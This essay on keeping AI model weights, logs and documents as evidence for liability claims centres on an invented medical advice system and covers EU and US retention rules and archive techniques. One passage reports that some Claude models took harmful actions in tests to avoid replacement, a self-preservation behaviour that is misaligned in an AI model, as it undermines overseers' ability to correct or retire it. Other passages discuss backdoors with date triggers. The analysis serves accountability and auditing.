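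Once a case is under way, a court can order a company to stop deleting evidence, as happened in the copyright litigation against OpenAI in New York. Newspaper publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. In May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had asked it to erase. OpenAI objected that this undermined its users' privacy. The duty to keep new logs ended that September, but OpenAI still had to preserve what it had already collected. In January 2026 a district judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give the claimants 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

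OpenAI said the preservation order did not affect its enterprise customers or business users whose contracts required it to store nothing. A hospital might well have such a contract to protect its patients. The order also covered conversations but not the weights of retired models, so it would have preserved ChatGPT's outputs without preserving the means to find out what else it might have produced.

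In related cases, authors are pursuing evidence about two datasets of books that OpenAI deleted in 2022, the year before the first of these lawsuits. In November 2025 the magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over internal messages about the deletion. An early deletion may therefore fall outside Rule 37(e) and still lead to awkward questions about why the company did it.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

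Even if a claimant proves a defect, the provider can avoid liability under the development-risk defence in Article 11 of the directive. To do so, it must prove that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The preamble refers to the most advanced knowledge accessible, not the provider's own knowledge, so an obscure but published method for finding backdoors could defeat the defence even if the provider had never heard of it.

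Late discovery can help the provider. If a backdoor went unnoticed for twelve years, including sixteen months of service and all the provider's tests, that suggests nobody could have found it, though it may be that nobody looked. Once the model is gone, neither side can test whether the detection methods of 2029 would have found the backdoor. Because the provider has to prove the defence, that uncertainty should count against the provider, which is another reason for a company not to delete its evidence.

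Early retirement may also help the provider. Article 11 refers to knowledge at the time of the product's launch or while it was within the manufacturer's control, and the "or" could allow a provider to choose the earlier date. The preamble does not settle the point, because one passage repeats both options and another mentions only the period of control. A provider controls a hosted model until it shuts the model down. If the whole period of control counts, a detection method published in mid-2029 would defeat the defence for the medical advice system, which was retired on 1 January 2030. A method published in 2031 would not, though the provider would have had to take account of it if it had kept the system running for another two years.

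An English case from 2001, A v National Blood Authority, suggests a limit to the defence. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions when producers knew some blood was infected but had no test to identify which bags. The judge held that the defence covers unknown risks but not known risks that cannot be detected in a particular item. Researchers had described backdoors in language models well before the invented system's launch in 2028, so on this view its provider could not call the risk unknown.

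The provider would reply that the defence in the directive depends on whether anyone could have discovered this particular defect, even if such defects were known to exist. English judgments do not bind courts in the EU, and the Court of Justice has not yet applied the defence to AI. The English approach seems fairer to patients, since the provider decided to sell a product with a known but undetectable risk, but AI companies could rarely use the defence under it.

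The defence is much weaker for ordinary wrong advice. Anyone could have found the wrong doses by asking the system enough questions and checking its answers against a pharmacology textbook. A published study of such errors would be stronger evidence that the knowledge was available.

Article 18 lets member states exclude the defence. A country that already excludes it can keep doing so if it notifies the European Commission by 9 December 2026. Under the old directive, Finland and Luxembourg never adopted it, and Spain excluded it for food and medicines. New exclusions must be limited to specific categories of products, serve the public interest and be proportionate. A government could try to meet those conditions for medical AI. Two patients with the same injury from the same model version might then get different results because they live in different countries.

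### The Post Office's Capture software

Britain has recently had to judge software decades after people used it. In 1992 the Post Office introduced Capture, an accounting program for small post offices and not an AI system, which it later replaced with the notoriously faulty Horizon system. Flinders reports in *Investigation finds 'reasonable likelihood' Post Office Capture software caused accounting losses* that between 1,500 and 2,000 subpostmasters, the people who ran these branches, used Capture. When their accounts showed unexplained shortfalls, the Post Office blamed them and prosecuted some.

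Concerns about Capture became public only in 2024, and the government asked the investigations firm Kroll to examine it. Kroll studied copies of the software and its data where available, according to a minister's letter to Parliament, *Report of the independent investigation into Capture accounting software* (Thomas, 2024). Kroll found a "reasonable likelihood" that Capture could have created shortfalls. It found no evidence that the Post Office's auditors, investigators or lawyers had taken account of known bugs in various versions of the software.

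Kroll could do this because copies still existed. Subpostmasters had run Capture on their own computers, and campaigners found floppy disks with the original software, according to The Week's *Post Office's Capture software to be reviewed over 'glitches'*. Customers of a hosted AI model don't have a copy of it.

Kroll's finding covered what Capture could do, but not what it did in any particular branch. That was enough for the UK government to promise compensation, according to its *Capture victims to receive redress*. Overturning a conviction is harder. The Post Office has no definitive list of who used Capture, and Flinders's *Post Office Capture appeals slowed by poor records* describes former subpostmasters searching for proof that they had used it. One of them, Steve Marston, said the Post Office's own records confirmed that he had.

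Patricia Owen's case shows the value of an examination made at the time. She ran a branch near Canterbury, and the Post Office seized her computer equipment in 1996. In 1997 her solicitors commissioned a report on Capture from a computing consultancy, which identified several faults that users might not notice. A jury still convicted her of theft in June 1998, according to the CCRC's *Owen, Patricia*. She died in 2003. In 2025 a retired computer expert found the report, which *Post Office scandal* (Robinson, 2025) calls "damning", in a garage.

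The Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, sent Owen's case to the Court of Appeal in October 2025. It has since referred Marston's, relying on both the 1997 report and Kroll's. By then the CCRC had received 37 applications about convictions from before Horizon. It had referred three, rejected eight and was still reviewing 25, while the remaining one turned out to concern Horizon. Flinders reports that the Post Office is contesting all three appeals. In *Capture convictions* (2026), a letter written in May, the Post Office's chair noted that no appeal court had yet examined the software.

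In the invented case, the patient with organ damage would face the same two tasks as the subpostmasters. If somebody found the advice system's weights in 2041, an expert could show that the system sometimes recommended dangerous doses. The patient would still need the clinic's records to show that the system had recommended one to her.

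## Which records laws and AI companies keep, and for how long

To win a case in 2041, the patients in the invented example would need records kept since 2029. Most of the legal retention periods described here end sooner, and none expressly covers a model's weights. A company can choose to keep more than the law requires, but data-protection law sometimes limits what it can keep, and fear of lawsuits may discourage it from creating records at all.

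### Documents under the AI Act

Most record-keeping duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview for the public, gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. Software that recommends drug doses would normally count as high-risk too, because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale. A general chatbot usually would not, even if many people ask it about their medicines.

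Article 18 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep certain documents for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. These are the technical documentation, the quality management records, the provider's declaration that the system complies with EU law, and any approvals and decisions from the outside assessment body. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text.

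The technical documentation is likely to help a claimant most, because it identifies the system's version and includes dated test reports. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which could leave out details that matter later. The provider keeps these papers for the authorities, so an injured patient would normally need a court order to see them.

A foreign provider's EU representative must also keep the technical documentation for the same ten years. Importers keep the instructions for use, which must state how accurate the system is. The stated accuracy could help a claimant show how much safety people were entitled to expect.

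In the invented case, the representative in Dublin should therefore still have the technical documentation after the American provider goes into liquidation in 2034. But the representative acts under a mandate from the provider, and the Act does not specify what happens to the documentation when that provider no longer exists. Each member state must make rules to keep documents available if a provider or representative based there goes bankrupt or closes. Irish rules would apply if the Dublin representative closed, but it is unclear whether they would apply if only the American company did.

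### Logs under the AI Act

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Ku and Siddiqui corrected their earlier draft, which had treated the Act as creating a single record-keeping period of 120 months.

A patient could argue that six months is too short for a medical system, since injuries from drugs can take years to appear. But the Act does not specify a longer period, so a provider that deleted its logs after seven months could argue that it had complied.

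Even logs that are kept might not contain the right information. The Act requires high-risk systems to record events that help people identify risks and monitor the system. It sets a detailed minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, where the log must include the time of each use and who checked the result. It does not expressly require a medical system to record the question, the answer or the model version. A longer retention period would help little if companies responded by logging less.

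### The postponement of the high-risk rules

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the AI Act itself, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for products already covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

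The hypothetical system went on sale on 1 September 2028, a month after the later date. If the provider had launched it that July, the duties would have applied only after a significant change to its design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. A hosted version released today and retired after the usual sixteen months would leave the market in about April 2028, before the duties for medical systems start.

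The regulation also allows the Commission to limit some duties, including those on documents and logs, where a product's own safety law gives at least equivalent protection. Medical device law already requires manufacturers to keep technical documentation for ten years after the last device reaches the market. Counting from the last device could extend the period for the invented system to about the end of 2039, but it would still end too early for the patients.

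Another change lets the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, require a company to keep any data and documents the office needs to check compliance. "Data" could arguably include weights. However, the power mainly concerns systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The office would also have to act before the company deleted anything, so the power is better suited to a suspected breach than to an injury nobody has noticed.

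### The EU code for general-purpose models

The maker of the underlying model may have separate records. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

The code's text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, commits signatories to protecting a model's documentation from unintended changes and to keeping earlier versions for ten years after the model goes on the market. The earlier versions are useful because companies revise their documentation, and an investigator needs the version from the right date. The chapter exempts most free and open-source models, but not the most powerful ones.

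The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) would have been slightly better for claimants because it counted the ten years from the model's withdrawal from the market. For a model with the same dates as the medical advice system, the period would have ended in January 2040 instead of September 2038. The difference would be larger for a model that stays on sale for many years.

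The European Commission notes that the safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, these providers must keep detailed safety and risk-management records for at least ten years, and reports of serious incidents for at least five. An incident report written in 2029 about dangerous doses could therefore be deleted in 2034. The patient injured through the backdoor might need that report because it could show that the developer ignored a warning.

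### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety documents. Developers can black out trade secrets and other sensitive details, but must keep the full information for five years. The law is about catastrophic risks, so these documents may contain nothing about ordinary medical errors.

New York's legislature first passed a stronger version of its RAISE Act, which would have required developers to keep details of their safety tests for as long as a model was in use and for five years afterwards, with enough information for outsiders to repeat the testing procedure. Later amendments brought the Act close to California's law, so it is probably safer to assume that developers will have to keep the blacked-out material for five years when the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

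Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. An audit gives a claimant a dated account from someone outside the company, but it is unlikely to show how a particular model answered questions about kidney patients.

### A proposal to penalise missing records

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, deals more directly with evidence for lawsuits. For at least six years after a model's release or deployment, developers of powerful general-purpose models would have to keep logs of its behaviour, test results, incident reports and records of who could override it or shut it down.

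If a developer could not produce these records for the relevant period, a court could draw an adverse inference on any question they would have helped answer. For example, missing test results could count against the developer when the court decided whether its testing was adequate. Unlike the federal rule on lost electronic evidence, the bill does not require proof that the developer meant to deprive the claimant of the information.

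The six-year retention period has two weaknesses. It appears to run from release for every record, so a developer would need to keep a log from the fifth year of a model's service for only one more year. It also fits badly with the same organisation's ARCH Act, which would allow six years to sue from the discovery of an injury, because the records could be gone before the injury is discovered. Once the retention period ended, a developer could probably delete the records without risking the inference, since it would no longer have a duty to keep them.

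The bill also excludes models designed and used only for a single, well-defined task. A specialised dosing system might therefore be exempt, although the general-purpose model it is built on might not be.

### How the periods compare

The table compares the main duties and proposals with Anthropic's promise to keep its weights.

| Rule or promise | Who keeps the records | What they keep | How long, and from when | Weights included? |
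|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 18 | Providers of high-risk systems | Technical documentation, quality-management papers, declaration and approvals | 10 years from market launch or first use | No |
| AI Act, Article 22 | EU representatives of foreign providers | Technical documentation, declaration, any certificate and the provider's contact details | 10 years from market launch or first use | No |
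| AI Act, Article 23 | Importers | Instructions for use, declaration and any certificate | 10 years from market launch or first use | No |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Automatic logs under their control | At least 6 months, with no starting point stated | No |
| EU code, transparency | Signatories with general-purpose models | Earlier versions of model documentation | 10 years from market launch | No |
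| EU code, safety and security | Signatories with the most advanced models | Safety records and serious incident reports | At least 10 years for safety records and 5 for incident reports | Not expressly |
| SB 53, California | Developers of the most powerful models | Information blacked out of published safety documents | 5 years | No |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act (proposal) | Developers of powerful general-purpose models | Logs, test results, override records and incident reports | At least 6 years from release or deployment | Not expressly |
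| Anthropic's promise | Anthropic | Released models and, since November 2025, models in significant internal use | At least the company's lifetime | Yes |

### The fifteen-year gap in the invented case

The ten-year retention period for documents in Article 18 of the AI Act matches the ordinary expiry period for claims under the product liability directive. Both start when the product goes on the market, so the documents should last as long as an ordinary claim. The directive allows 25 years for latent injuries, but the AI Act has no matching period for documents, and the 2026 amendments left the ten years unchanged.

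| Date | What happens in the invented case |
|---|---|
| December 2029 | The provider may delete a log from June 2029 |
| September 2034 | The six-year period in the Future of Life Institute's proposal would end |
| September 2038 | The AI Act's ten-year period for documents ends |
| June 2041 | The patient with organ damage learns the cause |
| June 2044 | That patient's three-year limitation period ends |
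| September 2053 | The outer limit for latent injuries ends |

The provider could therefore discard the documents fifteen years before the last possible claim. The patient with organ damage would start looking for them almost three years too late. Discarding them would not have broken Article 18, so their absence alone would not give a court a reason to presume a defect.

The clinic's own model has a similar gap. If the model counts as high-risk, the clinic has a provider's duties for it, and the ten-year record-keeping period ends in January 2040. A claim for latent injury could be possible until January 2055.

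Other laws may fill part of the gap. In Germany, doctors must generally keep a patient's file for ten years after treatment ends, so the file of someone treated into the 2030s could still exist in 2041. It would probably show the dose, but perhaps not whether a model had recommended it.

### Anthropic's promise to keep model weights

Anthropic gave four reasons for its November 2025 promise. In tests, some Claude models had taken harmful actions to avoid replacement when they had no other way to object. Some users value particular old models, and researchers can learn from comparing them with new ones. The fourth reason, which the company called the most speculative, was that models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences. The company did not mention lawsuits or injured people.

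The promise still helps claimants. It covers models that Anthropic uses extensively inside the company, so a harmful model that was never sold could be preserved too. Anthropic says it wants to be able to make old models available again, which requires a working copy.

Anthropic also promised to write a report on each retired model and keep it with the weights. Staff interview the model about its development and use, and record any preferences it has about future models. They first tried this with Claude Sonnet 3.6. An investigator should treat such an interview with caution, for the same reason that a model's explanation of its own answer is weak evidence. The company's analysis of how people used the model, kept with the interview, could be more useful.

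Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic kept it available and said it intended to grant requests for API access liberally, but this decision covered only Opus 3. Anthropic also gave the model a newsletter for its essays, because the model had asked in its interview for a way to share its reflections. Continued access is more useful to an investigator than a stored file, since an outside expert can test the model without a court order.

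Anthropic's promise to keep model weights might not outlast the company, and Anthropic did not specify who would receive the weights if it became insolvent. A liquidator could sell them to a buyer that had made no such promise, or stop paying to store them. The promise also gives outsiders no right to test a stored model, and a patient probably could not sue to enforce it.

### What other developers keep

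The retirement terms of OpenAI and Google Cloud do not specify what happens to a model's weights, so a lawyer should ask for the weights even if a provider's website lists the model as permanently unavailable.

Meta's Llama models are open-weight, so copies may survive outside the company. A company can also publish an older model's weights after moving on to a newer one, as xAI did with Grok 2 in August 2025. Such copies survive only if somebody stores them, and they may not include the hidden instructions and filters the company used in its own service.

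### When the law requires deletion

Conversations with a medical system contain health information. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how long a company may keep personal data. The AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs, unless data-protection law provides otherwise. Keeping every conversation for 25 years would be hard to justify for most systems.

People can also ask a company to erase their data, but the GDPR makes an exception for data needed for a legal claim. It also lets people require a company to keep data it no longer needs if they need it for their own claim. Both rules work well for someone who already has a dispute. But a patient who feels healthy has no reason to ask a company to keep their data, and the company may struggle to justify keeping everyone's data in case some of them fall ill.

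The 2026 amendments to the AI Act create a similar problem for evidence of discrimination. They allow companies to use sensitive data, such as information on health or ethnic origin, to find and correct bias, but require them to delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A later investigator might have a report concluding that a system treated all groups fairly, but no data to check it against.

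Regulators sometimes order companies to destroy models as well. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 the FTC required the company formerly called Weight Watchers to destroy algorithms built with data it had unlawfully collected from children. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in a 2024 opinion that authorities could order the erasure of a model developed with unlawfully processed data.

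Settlements can require deletion too. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to destroy pirated copies of books as part of a $1.5 billion settlement with authors. An investigator looking for poisoned documents might want to examine such training files.

Orders like these protect people whose data or work a company misused, but they can destroy evidence needed by people whom the model injured. A regulator could let an independent body keep a sealed copy for use in court, although the unlawfully obtained data would then be stored for longer. The conflict is usually less serious for weights than for conversations, which contain most of the personal information, and this is a good reason to set different retention periods for the two.

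### Whether liability discourages record-keeping

Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits can discourage companies from investigating risks and recording the results. Records of careful tests may help a company prove that it took reasonable care, but they may also help a claimant prove that the model caused the harm and that the company knew of the danger, which in the United States can lead to punitive damages on top of compensation. Companies also have commercial reasons to avoid bad test results. Regulators push the makers of cars and chemicals to test their products anyway, but he sees no comparable pressure on AI developers.

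He thinks strict liability would not solve this. Claimants would still have to prove causation, so evidence of causation would cost the company even more.

In his example, a developer can either offer a model through an API, which can log its use, or release the weights to everyone. If a criminal uses an open copy in a cyberattack, the victims may be unable to prove which model was involved. Releasing the weights can therefore make the developer safer in court, even though it is riskier for the public. Negligence law still gives the developer some reason to choose the API, because a jury might find the open release careless.

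Lawsuits can also reveal information. Ramakrishnan discusses work by Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira, who argue that negligence cases do this especially well because claimants have to investigate how a company made its decisions. He also cites Conor Dwyer Reynolds, who found in 2016 that private lawyers had directly helped start car recalls.

Early cases against AI developers give this some support. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week before releasing GPT-4o. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly, and pointed to its published safety results. Both sides had a reason to want records of that testing. This works less well for slow harms, because lawyers who bring a case in 2041 can search only what the company has kept.

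Ramakrishnan suggests several ways for legislatures to change the incentives. They could make a developer that injured somebody pay extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent experts to look for such risks. They could also make directors personally liable after a catastrophe for failing to hire those experts. He doubts these measures would be enough without checks before release.

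His argument is stronger for test results than for weights. A company can decide not to run a test, but it cannot sell a model without creating the weights, so it can only decide whether to keep them. A provider that trusts its model has good reason to keep them, since it may need a working copy to defend itself, but one that has begun to suspect a fault has more reason to delete them before anyone sues.

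If companies can choose whether to keep a model's weights, the missing models may tend to be the ones claimants most need to test. A fixed legal duty to keep weights would address this better than a company's promise, provided the duty began at release, before the company knew which models would turn out to be harmful.

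## Building an archive that can serve as evidence

Suppose the provider in the invented case decides to keep its medical advice system after retiring it. It asks a records officer to make sure that an expert can still run the system in 2041, and that a court will have reason to trust the result. The officer's work starts before the release and ends when the last claim expires:

1. Before the release, collect the model and everything it runs with, then start it on a machine that has never run it. Anything missing will stop the model or change its answers.
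2. On release day, 1 September 2028, compute a hash of every file, get an outside timestamp for the hashes, and let an auditor check that the files are the model now answering customers.
3. While the system is in service, add a dated entry whenever somebody changes a hidden instruction, a filter, a reference document or the software.
4. Before the shutdown on 1 January 2030, run a last set of tests and save the raw answers. After that date nobody can compare the archive with the live service.
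5. After the shutdown, prove every three months that the files still exist, and restore the model once a year.
6. Keep everything until at least September 2053, when the outer limit for latent injuries ends, and longer if a claim is under way.

### What to store with the weights

A model's weights can't answer a question without software to run them, and most commercial services add instructions and filters that customers never see.

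| What to store | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Weights, in the compressed form that customers used | A differently compressed copy may give different answers |
| Tokenizer, which turns text into numbered pieces, and the template that arranges a conversation | The model receives the wrong input and may produce nonsense |
| Serving software, including drivers and custom code | The model may not start, or may round its sums differently |
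| Type and number of chips, and how they shared the work | Nobody can tell whether a changed answer comes from the model or the machine |
| System prompts, the hidden instructions that the provider adds | The restored model may leave out a warning that patients saw |
| Filters on questions and answers | An expert may blame the system for an answer that no patient could have received |
| Sampling settings, such as the degree of randomness | Repeated runs produce a different range of answers |
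| Documents that the system looked up | Nobody can tell whether a wrong dose came from the weights or an outdated table |
| Training-data manifest, a dated list of sources with their hashes and proportions | Nobody can trace a poisoned document or rebuild the mixture |
| Test results, with the raw answers | Nobody can show what the provider knew at release |
| Selected logs | Nobody can compare the restored model with the answers real patients received |

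The officer should also save the small items that help trace models derived from the retired one, such as a fingerprint of its weights and its answers to a set of test prompts.

Omitting even a minor detail from the archive can greatly change a restored model's outputs. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that Llama 3.2's conversation template inserts the current date into the hidden instructions. When their tests ran across two calendar days, the date change alone caused up to 37.6% of prompts to give different outputs on different chips. An expert who restores the advice system in 2041 would therefore have to set its date back to 2029. The date would matter even more if a backdoor used the year as its trigger.

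The dated entries for later changes are as important as the release-day files. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recommends aviation as a model for AI documentation. Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, requires records that let an authority trace a program throughout its life. Without similar records, the archive would contain only the advice system as it was in September 2028, but a patient injured a year later may have used it with different instructions and filters.

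### A standard package for each decision

Ku and Siddiqui propose a standard form, the Verification-Time Preservation Package, for some of these records. Each package covers one decision that relied on a model, such as a recommended dose.

| Part of the package | What it would contain for a recommended dose |
|---|---|
| Decision | The dose, the time and a reference to the resulting prescription |
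| Model | Provider, version, sampling settings and whether anyone can still run the model |
| Basis for the decision | The patient data, instructions, rules and documents used, or their hashes |
| Origin | Who made the decision and who assembled the package, with a hash and any signature |
| Outside check | Who verified the package, when, and whether they were independent |
| Stability tests | How often the answer changed when somebody repeated the question |
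| What-if tests | The answers with and without one chosen change to the question |
| Type of explanation | Whether the stated reason came from the model or from fixed rules |
| Limits | Questions that nobody tested and that may become impossible to answer |

An outsider who checks the package must sign it with a key that neither the decision-maker nor the package's author controls. A company's own statement that the check took place is not enough. Somebody must also confirm that the basis for the decision was recorded by the time the decision was made, so that a clinic can't write a convincing justification afterwards. Software can check that every field is present, but Ku and Siddiqui point out that it can't establish who controls a signing key.

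The package records only whether the model is available, in escrow or gone, with a reference to any arrangement for keeping it. It does not store the model itself, which an expert would still need for any question the saved what-if tests don't cover. It has no field for a training-data manifest and no dedicated field for the type of chip.

Ku and Siddiqui's proposal does not cover privacy, trade secrets or the rules on what evidence a court may admit. They have tested the file format but do not report using it in a working service. A provider with millions of answers a month would probably store the shared material once and refer to it by its hash, keeping full packages for high-risk decisions. The package is best used alongside a complete archive of the model.

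### Fixing the files at release

A hash computed in 2041 does not show what a file contained in 2028. The officer therefore sends the release-day hashes, but not the files, to a timestamping service, which signs the hashes together with the time it received them.

One short code can be used to check every file in the archive. *Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts* (Tadi, Gopalachari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the owner hashes each file together with its name, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until a single 32-byte code, the root, remains. Changing any file changes the root. The system publishes the root on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that the storage company cannot secretly edit.

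This structure also lets a provider disclose one file without the others. For an archive of 10,000 files, 14 hashes are enough to show that a file belongs to the registered set. The provider could give a court its release-day system prompt and prove it is the original, while keeping the weights secret.

Hash methods become insecure over the decades an archive has to last. Tadi and colleagues note that researchers broke SHA-1, once a standard method, in 2017 by producing two different files with the same hash. The officer should use SHA-256 or something stronger, and timestamp the whole archive again with a newer method before the old one becomes unsafe. Waiting until afterwards would be too late, because somebody could already have substituted a forged file.

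### Why the same model can give different answers

A model with the same weights may give different answers to the same question even with randomness switched off. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add a long list of numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds up to 1,010. The differences inside a language model are much smaller, but they can change which of two almost tied words comes next, and the rest of the answer depends on that word.

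The order of the sums depends partly on how busy the service is, because servers process several customers' requests together in a batch. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) kept one request the same and changed only the others in its batch. With ordinary batching, the outputs agreed in 52.59% of comparisons. Most such differences may be harmless changes of wording, but in another test, 2 of 188 requests produced a different command to an outside program. *CoRun* (2026) cites earlier work in which the best and worst task scores from repeated runs of hosted models differed by up to 70%, even with settings that should have fixed the output. In principle, a patient could have received a wrong dose partly because of how many other people were using the service at the time.

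In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the software gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs of a model with 8 billion weights, but reduced the server's throughput by about 61.5%. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, puts the reduction at about 20%.

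Later designs try to reduce this slowdown. *CoRun* fills unused places in a batch so that the batch's shape stays constant. *LLM-42* (2026) produces an answer quickly, checks it against a repeatable calculation, and rolls it back if the two disagree. Like *BlockLock*, it can be limited to the requests that need it, so a provider could make dosing advice repeatable without slowing down other requests.

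A setting labelled "deterministic" does not guarantee matching results. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested such modes in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs. Three of the four configurations matched every time with one Llama model, but all four produced mismatches with a Gemma model. They also built a program with a formal proof that batching and scheduling cannot change the result. It matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but was slower than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang.

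Changing the chips adds another difficulty because each type may add and round differently. Cooper and colleagues wrote software that fixes the order of the sums on three generations of NVIDIA chips, and the results were identical in all seven test calculations. The software covers the multiplications that make up most of a model's work, but not every step.

For a records officer, Cankaya's approach is probably the most useful, because it works with ordinary serving software. Cankaya found that an expert can reproduce an output exactly if the provider records five things:

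- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the compressed form used
- how the provider divided the model among its chips
- all software versions and custom code
- the batch size at each step

Most of these rarely change, and recording the batch size takes only one number per step. Some compressed models were an exception because their software sums numbers in whatever order they arrive. No record can make those models repeatable, so a provider of medical advice should avoid that software from the start.

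Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on an ordinary processor. It matched every internal value in the tested parts of a model with 4 billion weights. An expert in 2041 may therefore not need a working chip from 2029. The program does not yet cover chips from makers other than NVIDIA or the "mixture of experts" design that most leading models use. It is also slow, but that matters little when checking a few hundred disputed answers.

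### Restoring the model every year

Only a test run can show whether the archive works. Somebody who did not build the archive should start the model from the stored files alone, on a machine with no internet connection. That person then asks the reference questions the officer asked on release day and compares the new answers with the old ones.

A single overall score would not distinguish a reworded answer from a changed dose. If the restored model gives identical text for 610 of 1,000 reference questions and the same dose for 991, the officer should record both figures and the nine questions whose doses changed. Where possible, the comparison should also include the model's internal values, which can reveal drift before the text changes.

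Software updates are a common cause of drift. Cankaya found that a model's internal values differed by 1% to 5% between versions 11.8 and 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running calculations on its chips. The values were identical between 12.8 and 12.9 on the chip tested. The officer should therefore keep the original software even after moving the model to a newer version, and change one component at a time.

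These yearly records matter in court because a provider could argue that restoring the model caused it to give a dangerous dose. That argument is weak if the model has given the same dose in every test since 2028. If its doses began to change when the officer moved it to new chips in 2036, the provider may be right, and the expert should go back to the original setup or an emulation of it.

Investigators can measure how often the system recommended a dangerous dose without reproducing its answers exactly. Exact reproduction matters more when the dispute is about one particular answer, or about whether the archived model is the right one.

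### Proof of retention, step by step

A provider can report that it restores its model every year, but outsiders would have to take its word for this. A proof of retention lets them check that the company still holds the registered file without receiving a copy. The basic method comes from Ateniese, Burns and colleagues (2007), in *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores*, who designed it for people who store files with a company they do not trust. Adapted to a retired model, it would work as follows:

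1. The auditor divides the file into numbered blocks. A file of 2 terabytes contains two million blocks of 1 megabyte.
2. The auditor uses a secret key to compute a short tag for each block. The provider stores the tags with the file, and the auditor keeps the key.
3. Every three months, the auditor picks 300 blocks at random and sends the provider a challenge that identifies them.
4. The provider reads those blocks and combines them with their tags into one short answer.
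5. The auditor checks the answer with the key. If any of the chosen blocks is missing, the provider has practically no chance of producing a valid answer.

In the original design, the file's owner makes the tags and somebody else stores the file. An AI company would do both, and with the secret key it could make valid tags for blocks it had never stored. The auditor therefore has to make the tags, preferably on the company's premises so that no copy of the weights leaves the building.

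If a share *p* of the blocks is missing, the chance that *c* random checks find the loss is about 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᶜ*. With 1% missing, 300 checks find the loss about 95% of the time, and 460 checks about 99%. The size of the file makes almost no difference to these odds. For the 2-terabyte model, the provider has to read only 300 megabytes to run 300 checks.

Small losses are much harder to find. If 200 of the two million blocks are missing, 300 checks have only a 3% chance of finding the loss, and repeating them every quarter for ten years raises the chance to about 70%. Yet losing those 200 megabytes of weights could make the model useless as evidence.

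A longer paper by much the same team, *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, deals with this by adding error-correcting codes, which create spare blocks that the provider can use to rebuild lost ones. The provider can then usually repair any loss small enough to escape the checks. With reasonable settings, this cut the chance of undetected and irreparable damage from about one in a hundred to one in ten billion.

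Tadi and colleagues use a simpler check, in which the auditor downloads randomly chosen files and compares them with the published root. Checking 300 of 1,000 files detected a 1% loss 97% of the time. This works for test reports, but a provider is unlikely to let an outsider download its weights. The provider could encrypt the weights first, but the check would then show only that it still had the encrypted file, not that it still had the key.

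### Linking the registered file to the deployed model

Tadi and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot detect data that was already wrong when the owner registered it. A provider could register two terabytes of zeros instead of the model, keep them intact and pass every check. A more likely problem is that the provider registers the version that passed its safety tests while customers use a later one.

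While the model is in service, an auditor has to confirm that the registered files are the model customers are using. The auditor would send questions to the live service from ordinary customer accounts, so that the provider could not direct them to a special copy. The auditor would then load the registered files at the provider's premises and run the same questions under the recorded conditions, including the batch sizes. If the answers matched, the auditor would sign a statement linking the file hashes to the service, version name and date. Repeating the test unannounced would make it risky for the provider to switch models later.

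Exact matches would be strong evidence, because Cankaya found that rounding differences can reveal the hardware and software as well as the model. The formula for missing blocks also gives the number of samples needed here. If a provider misreported one answer in a thousand, 3,200 random samples would have a 96% chance of including at least one misreported answer.

Cryptography may eventually help prove which model produced an answer. *VRMaaS* (2026) describes a service that proves which weights it used in a calculation. A checker confirms that those weights belong to the registered set, so the provider cannot run one model and attach the proof to another. The system is for reward models, which score other models' answers, and proving every step of generating a long medical answer would probably take much more computation.

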